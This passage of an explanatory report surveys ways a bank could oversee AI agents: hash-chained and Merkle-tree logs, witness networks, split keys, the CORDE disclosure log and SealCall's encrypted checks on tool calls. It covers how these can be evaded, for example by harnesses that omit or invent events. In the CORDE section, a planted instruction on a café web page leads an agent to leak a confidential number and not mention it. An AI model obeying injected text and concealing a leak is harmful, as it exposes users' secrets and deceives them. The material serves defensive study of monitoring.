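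The false alarm rate determines how much work the bank's staff has to do. Suppose the software reviews 1,000 sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, and the bank suffers two thefts a year. The staff would investigate about 365 false alarms a year to find the two thefts. A bank can manage one false alarm a day. If the rate were one in 100, the staff would have ten a day and would probably start closing them without reading the conversations.

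A large customer can test the monitoring software itself without waiting for the companies to publish. The bank's testing team could run 50 invented attacks through ordinary accounts over several weeks and count the alerts. If the software caught 40, the bank would estimate a detection rate of 80%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Under OpenAI's system, it would be wise for the bank to tell OpenAI before the test. The result would apply only to attacks like the invented ones, and a real attacker may take more time than the testing team has.

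## Tamper-evident records and checks on encrypted data

The bank can see how often the review software reads its stored conversations, and its tool gateway records what its agents do. Both records are useful only if nobody has altered them. In the Greek wiretapping case, the intruders could switch off the command log together with the alarm meant to protect it. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect that an intruder has changed an entry, though it can't prevent the change.

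### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which the hash stored with each entry eᵢ also covers the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash depends on the hash before it. If an intruder changes entry 5,000 in a gateway's log, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every later hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping. A sealed machine uses much the same method to measure its software at startup.

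Hash chains are slow to check. An auditor who holds only the latest hash has to work through every later entry to verify an early one. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million. Their alternative, based on a Merkle tree, needs 3 kilobytes.

A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single hash called the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe the trees behind the public logs of website certificates, using a log with seven entries, d₀ to d₆, as an example. To prove that d₃ is in the log, its operator supplies three hashes: c, the hash of d₂; g, which covers d₀ and d₁; and l, which covers the last three entries. The auditor then takes four steps:

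1. Hash d₃ to get d.
2. Compute h = H(c ‖ d), which covers d₂ and d₃.
3. Compute k = H(g ‖ h), which covers the first four entries.
4. Compute H(k ‖ l) and compare it with the root.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log with a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up about 640 bytes.

The auditor can also check that nobody has altered earlier entries. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, and the auditor kept its root, k. The operator now supplies l, and the auditor checks that H(k ‖ l) equals today's root. If it does, the first four entries haven't changed.

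All this takes very little time or storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combined a hash chain with Merkle trees to record the actions of AI agents, which typically added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The bank's gateway handles 300,000 tool calls a day, so it would need about 14 seconds of extra processing and 154 megabytes of storage per day.

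### What an intact log can still hide

An intruder who controls the log can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. Deleting the most recent entries is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed genomes, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so the shortened log looks intact. To detect the deletion, the bank has to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the intruder can't reach.

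Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a root on a public blockchain after every 100 events, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. The bank would pay about $7 a day and publish a root roughly every 29 seconds. An intruder could still rewrite the entries made since the last root and write false ones after breaking in.

The log's operator can also keep two valid histories and show one to the bank and the other to an auditor. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can get around their checks this way. The usual remedy is for independent witnesses to sign each root after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If there are 15 witnesses, readers can accept only roots that at least eight have signed. Two conflicting histories would then need at least 16 signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*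 describes a network of 15 such devices, held by different custodians. One team runs the network, though, so the witnesses are less independent than 15 separately run devices would be. The witnesses also don't check whether the log's entries are true.

Omissions are harder to detect, because a hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the harness, the program that runs an agent's tools and usually writes its log. They made one harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. Its hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

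Harnesses also lose events when no one interferes. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and asks the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, the records of 19 lacked tool calls that the model had made.

Comparing a record with a second one kept outside the harness reveals tampering far better than reading the record carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, an AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers also logged, outside the harness, everything that passed between the harness and the model, then looked for events that appeared in only one of the two records. On new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no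 false alarms on 84 clean records.

The bank's gateway can serve as this second record for tool calls. For conversations, even under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider could store a Merkle root of each day's exchanges and delete the text. It could then check any conversation the bank submitted in an appeal against that root. The provider would need to mix a random number into each hash so that no one could guess short prompts from the hashes, and the bank would need to keep those numbers with its copy.

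Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window and the mail server shows delivery, but the server that issues formal permissions has no record of approval. This one exception is enough to refute the claim. For another email, the permission server's log is missing, so nobody can tell whether the agent broke the rule. Supporting the claim would require a matching approval for every email the mail server delivered.

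A complete log is useless if nobody reads it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a certificate authority issued twelve unauthorized certificates for the IP address of Cloudflare's DNS resolver. The first dated from February 2024, but Cloudflare, which runs certificate logs itself, learned of them only when outsiders told it around the start of September 2025. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes Cloudflare's admission: "We failed three times." One reason was that its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses.

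### Keeping secrets inside the log

A hash chain makes changes to the log detectable but doesn't keep anyone from reading it. To keep the entries private, the gateway can encrypt each one with an auditor's public key. An intruder who takes over the gateway can then read new entries as they arrive, but would have to steal the auditor's private key to read the old ones.

Bindschaedler and colleagues limit the damage by giving every event its own encryption key, which their software derives from a master key. If an auditor needs three events out of a thousand, the operator hands over three keys. But a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it.

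The bank can also split a key among several people so that no one can read the log alone. For a split in which any two of three people can recover the key, the bank represents the key as a number s, picks a random number a, and works modulo a large prime p:

f(x) = s + ax mod p.

The three people receive the shares f(1), f(2) and f(3). The first two people can recover the key as s = 2f(1) − f(2), and any other pair can recover it with a similar formula. One share reveals nothing about the key because a is random, so every value of s remains equally likely.

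Requiring every share of a split decryption key is risky because losing one share makes the data unreadable. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that an international association of cryptographers split the key to its online election among three trustees and needed all three to count the votes. One trustee lost their share, so the association had to hold the election again, this time requiring only two of the three. If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing a share in a given year, a system that needs all three shares has a 14% chance of failing that year, and one that needs two has a 0.7% chance. However, requiring only two shares also lets two trustees collude without the third.

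Splitting the key also helps against theft. If each share has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, a thief has about a 0.03% chance of getting two of the three, compared with 1% for an unsplit key. But the rule for how many shares are required also has to be secure. Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* describes a system for running logs inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), in which several members hold shares of a recovery key and can change the number required at any time.

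Encryption also lets the operator delete content without breaking the chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the hashes cover a fingerprint of each item and the decision about it, but not the encrypted text. The operator can erase the text after a few days, add an entry recording the deletion, and still verify the whole log. The bank could therefore still verify its tool records after deleting the full arguments.

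### CORDE: no disclosure without a record

When a provider runs agents for a bank inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the bank can verify which software is running but can't see what data leaves. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) describes CORDE, a system that records these transfers. User data stays inside the TEE by default. The software may send it to an outside service or to the provider only after recording its exact contents, the recipient and a reason in a log that the user can inspect.

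Suppose the bank uses a research agent that runs inside the provider's TEE, and the agent wants to search the web:

1. Before sending any data, the bank's software checks the attestation of the inference service and learns the public key of the log that the service is tied to.
2. When the agent produces a search query, the service sends the log a declaration naming the user, the query, the search engine and the reason.
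3. The log, which runs in separate TEEs, stores the declaration permanently and confirms that it has done so.
4. The service sends the query. If it gets no confirmation, it sends nothing.
5. Later, the bank asks for its declarations. The log signs the number of the latest one, n, together with a random number that the bank has just chosen.
6. The bank checks the signatures and makes sure that it has every declaration from 1 to n.

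The random number prevents the provider from replaying an older, shorter answer. The public key prevents it from declaring data to one log and showing the bank a different log, because the log's private key is generated inside a TEE and never leaves it.

The harder task is making sure that no code in the inference service skips step 2. CORDE's software marks everything derived from a user's prompt as confined, including summaries and search queries. Functions that send data out accept only values that the log has confirmed, and each confirmed value can be used only once. An automatic checker also looks for code that could leak data by another route, such as writing it to a file. It examined 41,622 low-level statements in under eight minutes. The checker doesn't cover some components, including the program that runs the model, so somebody has to review them separately.

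#### An injected instruction

Shiina and colleagues demonstrate the system with an attack on an agent. A user gives the agent a confidential reference number and asks it not to send the number to outside services. Later the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a planted instruction to open a second web address that includes the reference number, supposedly for verification, and not to mention this. The agent obeys, then replies only that the café is open from 7 AM to 7 PM.

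The user finds the leak by reading the declarations, one of which shows the address with the number in it. The user then asks the provider to investigate, leaving the number out of the request. The provider's staff can't read the conversation, so they question a second AI agent that runs inside the TEE and can read it. The agent's report correctly identifies the text on the web page as the cause and omits the number. This report also leaves the TEE, so the service declares it first, and the user can read exactly what the provider received.

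The investigating agent partly solves the problem of diagnosing faults in a sealed system, but the provider has to trust the agent's account, and the user has to trust the model to leave out the secrets. The stated reasons are also less informative than they sound. The reason recorded for the leaked number was that the service was executing a tool the model had selected, and the service could have recorded the same reason for a harmless search.

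#### How much it slows an agent

The researchers ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The tasks took an average of 153.66 seconds without CORDE and 154.34 with it, an increase of 0.44%. The agent made the same tool calls and gave the same answers either way. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds.

The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. The model also completed only 13% of the tasks. CORDE spent 0.8 seconds per task on declarations. If a faster model finished each task in 15 seconds, that would add about 5%, which a user would still hardly notice.

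In a separate test, the log stored about 880 declarations a second. The bank's 300,000 tool calls a day average 3.5 a second, so one log could serve many such customers. In the AppWorld tasks, all 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a declaration, including the tool names and arguments. This is good evidence that the software works in normal use. Tests with deliberate failures also went as intended, but the researchers don't claim a formal proof.

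#### What the user has to trust

CORDE doesn't prevent or undo leaks. The café's attacker had the reference number before the user could read the declaration. To notice the leak among many routine declarations, the bank would also need software to search them for unfamiliar addresses or account numbers.

The design assumes that the provider would like to read users' data but avoids doing so if users could detect it. This is probably true of a well-known company with business customers, but an intruder who has taken over a staff account may not care about being caught later. In the demonstration, the provider wrote both the investigating agent's instructions and the stated reason, so such an intruder might be able to ask that agent for a customer's secrets. The log would accurately record the result of the request, but the service would still send that result to the intruder.

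A dishonest provider could also hide information in a harmless-looking report, or declare a block of data that only it can decrypt. Shiina and colleagues assume the provider won't do either, because the evidence would stay in the log. They also leave out leaks through timing and what the recipient does with the data afterwards.

CORDE also depends on its hardware, because it assumes that nobody can return the log's TEE to an earlier state. The prototype ran on AMD's SEV-SNP, and the DDRop attack makes this type of hardware read back old memory, so a cloud host with physical access might be able to violate that assumption. The attack is less of a worry if the host and the provider are separate companies that don't cooperate.

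The log is also a new store of sensitive data, since it holds a copy of everything that left. The data is encrypted, but a thief who logs in as the bank could read the bank's declarations. If the log's machines crash badly enough, the records become unavailable, and users can't easily tell whether it was an accident or a cover-up.

CORDE would record nothing about the bank's coding agent, because the agent runs on programmers' laptops and the model's tool calls go back to the user as ordinary replies, which don't count as disclosures. A thief who used the bank's stolen key with an agent on another computer would leave no declarations either.

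The system would be more useful for checking a provider's review software. Shiina and colleagues suggest using it alongside OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. If the software searched the bank's conversations for merger plans instead of malware, the bank could see every message the search sent out, though it still couldn't see the search itself. The provider could still leak a little data through its choice of alerts, because CORDE records how much data leaves but doesn't limit it.

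### Checking encrypted tool calls

CORDE's monitors read plain text inside a TEE, so a flaw in the hardware or software can expose that text. Homomorphic encryption avoids this risk by letting a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Only the person with the key can read the result. Homomorphic encryption is far too slow to run a large model, but a safety check can be a much smaller calculation.

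Luo, Ma and colleagues built SealCall, a check of this kind for agents' tool calls (*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, October 2026). They designed it for an outside company that specialises in spotting dangerous calls. To judge a call, the company would normally need to read the user's instructions, the call itself and the agent's earlier actions.

Suppose the bank lets an agent read internal price lists but tells it to send a customer only the public quotation. The agent now proposes to send an email:

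1. A controller, which is a program on the bank's own machines, holds the email back. It collects the user's instructions, the proposed call and the relevant parts of the history.
2. It converts these into a list of 256 numbers, z, that represents their meaning and structure.
3. It encrypts z and sends it to the auditor.
4. The auditor has 16 examples of unsafe calls, p₁ to p₁₆, in the same form and encrypted under the same key. It multiplies z by each example, number by number, and adds up the products. The results, which stay encrypted, measure how similar the email is to each example.
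5. The controller decrypts the 16 results and blocks the email if the highest one reaches a set threshold.
6. Otherwise it checks that the call hasn't changed in the meantime and releases it.

The encryption method, CKKS, gives approximate answers. The errors were so small that they never changed a decision in 760 test calculations.

#### Accuracy and delay

The researchers tested SealCall on 1,252 tool calls that other researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.840. It wrongly blocked 11% of the safe calls. At that rate, it would block more than 30,000 harmless calls by the bank's agents every day. The rate may be lower on ordinary office work than on a test built around attacks, but it would have to be far lower for SealCall to be practical.

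Other results suggest that SealCall doesn't yet use the private context well. With the threshold set to limit false alarms, a simple classifier given only the tool's name scored 0.846, compared with 0.812 for SealCall. On this test, the bank could have done slightly better with metadata that it could share at much less risk.

The evaluation also included 80 pairs of cases with the same proposed call and history but different authorisation, for example because the user had approved a different recipient. Each case came in two wordings. SealCall didn't get all four decisions right for any pair. This is a serious weakness because the bank often wants to know whether the agent may send these records to this recipient.

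The encrypted calculation took 0.176 seconds per call, about 9,000 times as long as the 19 microseconds it took without encryption. Preparing the text brought the total to 0.663 seconds, not counting the time to send the data. A session with 300 tool calls would therefore run more than three minutes longer. The encrypted messages total nearly half a megabyte per call, so the bank and the auditor would exchange about 139 gigabytes a day.

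Logistic regression, a different scoring method, was more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.913, and faster, taking 0.043 seconds for the encrypted step. The poor accuracy is therefore due to SealCall's scoring, not to encrypted checking in general. But logistic regression also failed the authorisation test.

#### What the auditor learns

The auditor can see when requests arrive and how large they are. It can't tell what the agent was doing or whether the controller blocked it, unless it can observe the agent's later activity some other way.

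This protects the bank's secrets, but the auditor can no longer see activity across its customers, which is what makes an outside company worth hiring. It can't discover new attacks from the traffic it handles and has to find examples of attacks elsewhere.

SealCall also assumes that the auditor does the calculation honestly. A dishonest auditor could return encrypted numbers that make every call look safe, and the controller could not tell. Luo and colleagues say that preventing this would require a further method to prove the calculation was correct.

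The auditor's examples aren't secret from the bank, because a controller can work them out by sending specially chosen queries. The auditor could therefore send the examples to the bank, which could run the check on its own machines in 19 microseconds without sharing anything. Encrypted checking would make more sense if it also kept the examples secret, so that a dishonest customer couldn't use them to design an attack that passes. Luo and colleagues describe keeping the examples secret as a separate goal that would need a different protocol.

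### Trust, cost and later investigation

| | Whom the bank must trust | Added cost | Whether a person can investigate later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log with a split key | Whoever writes the entries, most of the witnesses, and the key holders not to collude | 48 microseconds per event | Yes, for anything recorded, if enough key holders agree |
| CORDE | The hardware and its maker, the reviewed code, and the provider's wish to avoid detection | 43 milliseconds per disclosure | Yes, for data that left; the provider can ask about the rest only through an AI agent |
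| SealCall | Its own controller, and the auditor to calculate honestly | 0.66 seconds per tool call | Only from records that the bank keeps itself |

The bank could start with the log, which is cheap and needs no special hardware, as long as the bank also keeps a second record to compare with the log. CORDE is worth adding when an agent or a monitor runs on somebody else's sealed machine. SealCall is the only one of the three that can stop a harmful call before it happens, but its error rate is too high for routine use.

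None of them deals with a thief who spreads an attack over several companies' keys. CORDE tracks each user's data separately and blocks any attempt to combine data from two users, so a monitor built on it couldn't compare their conversations. SealCall examines one call at a time, along with the history of the same task. A tamper-evident log could help investigators from the five companies trust one another's records, but only after somebody had realised that the five cases were connected.
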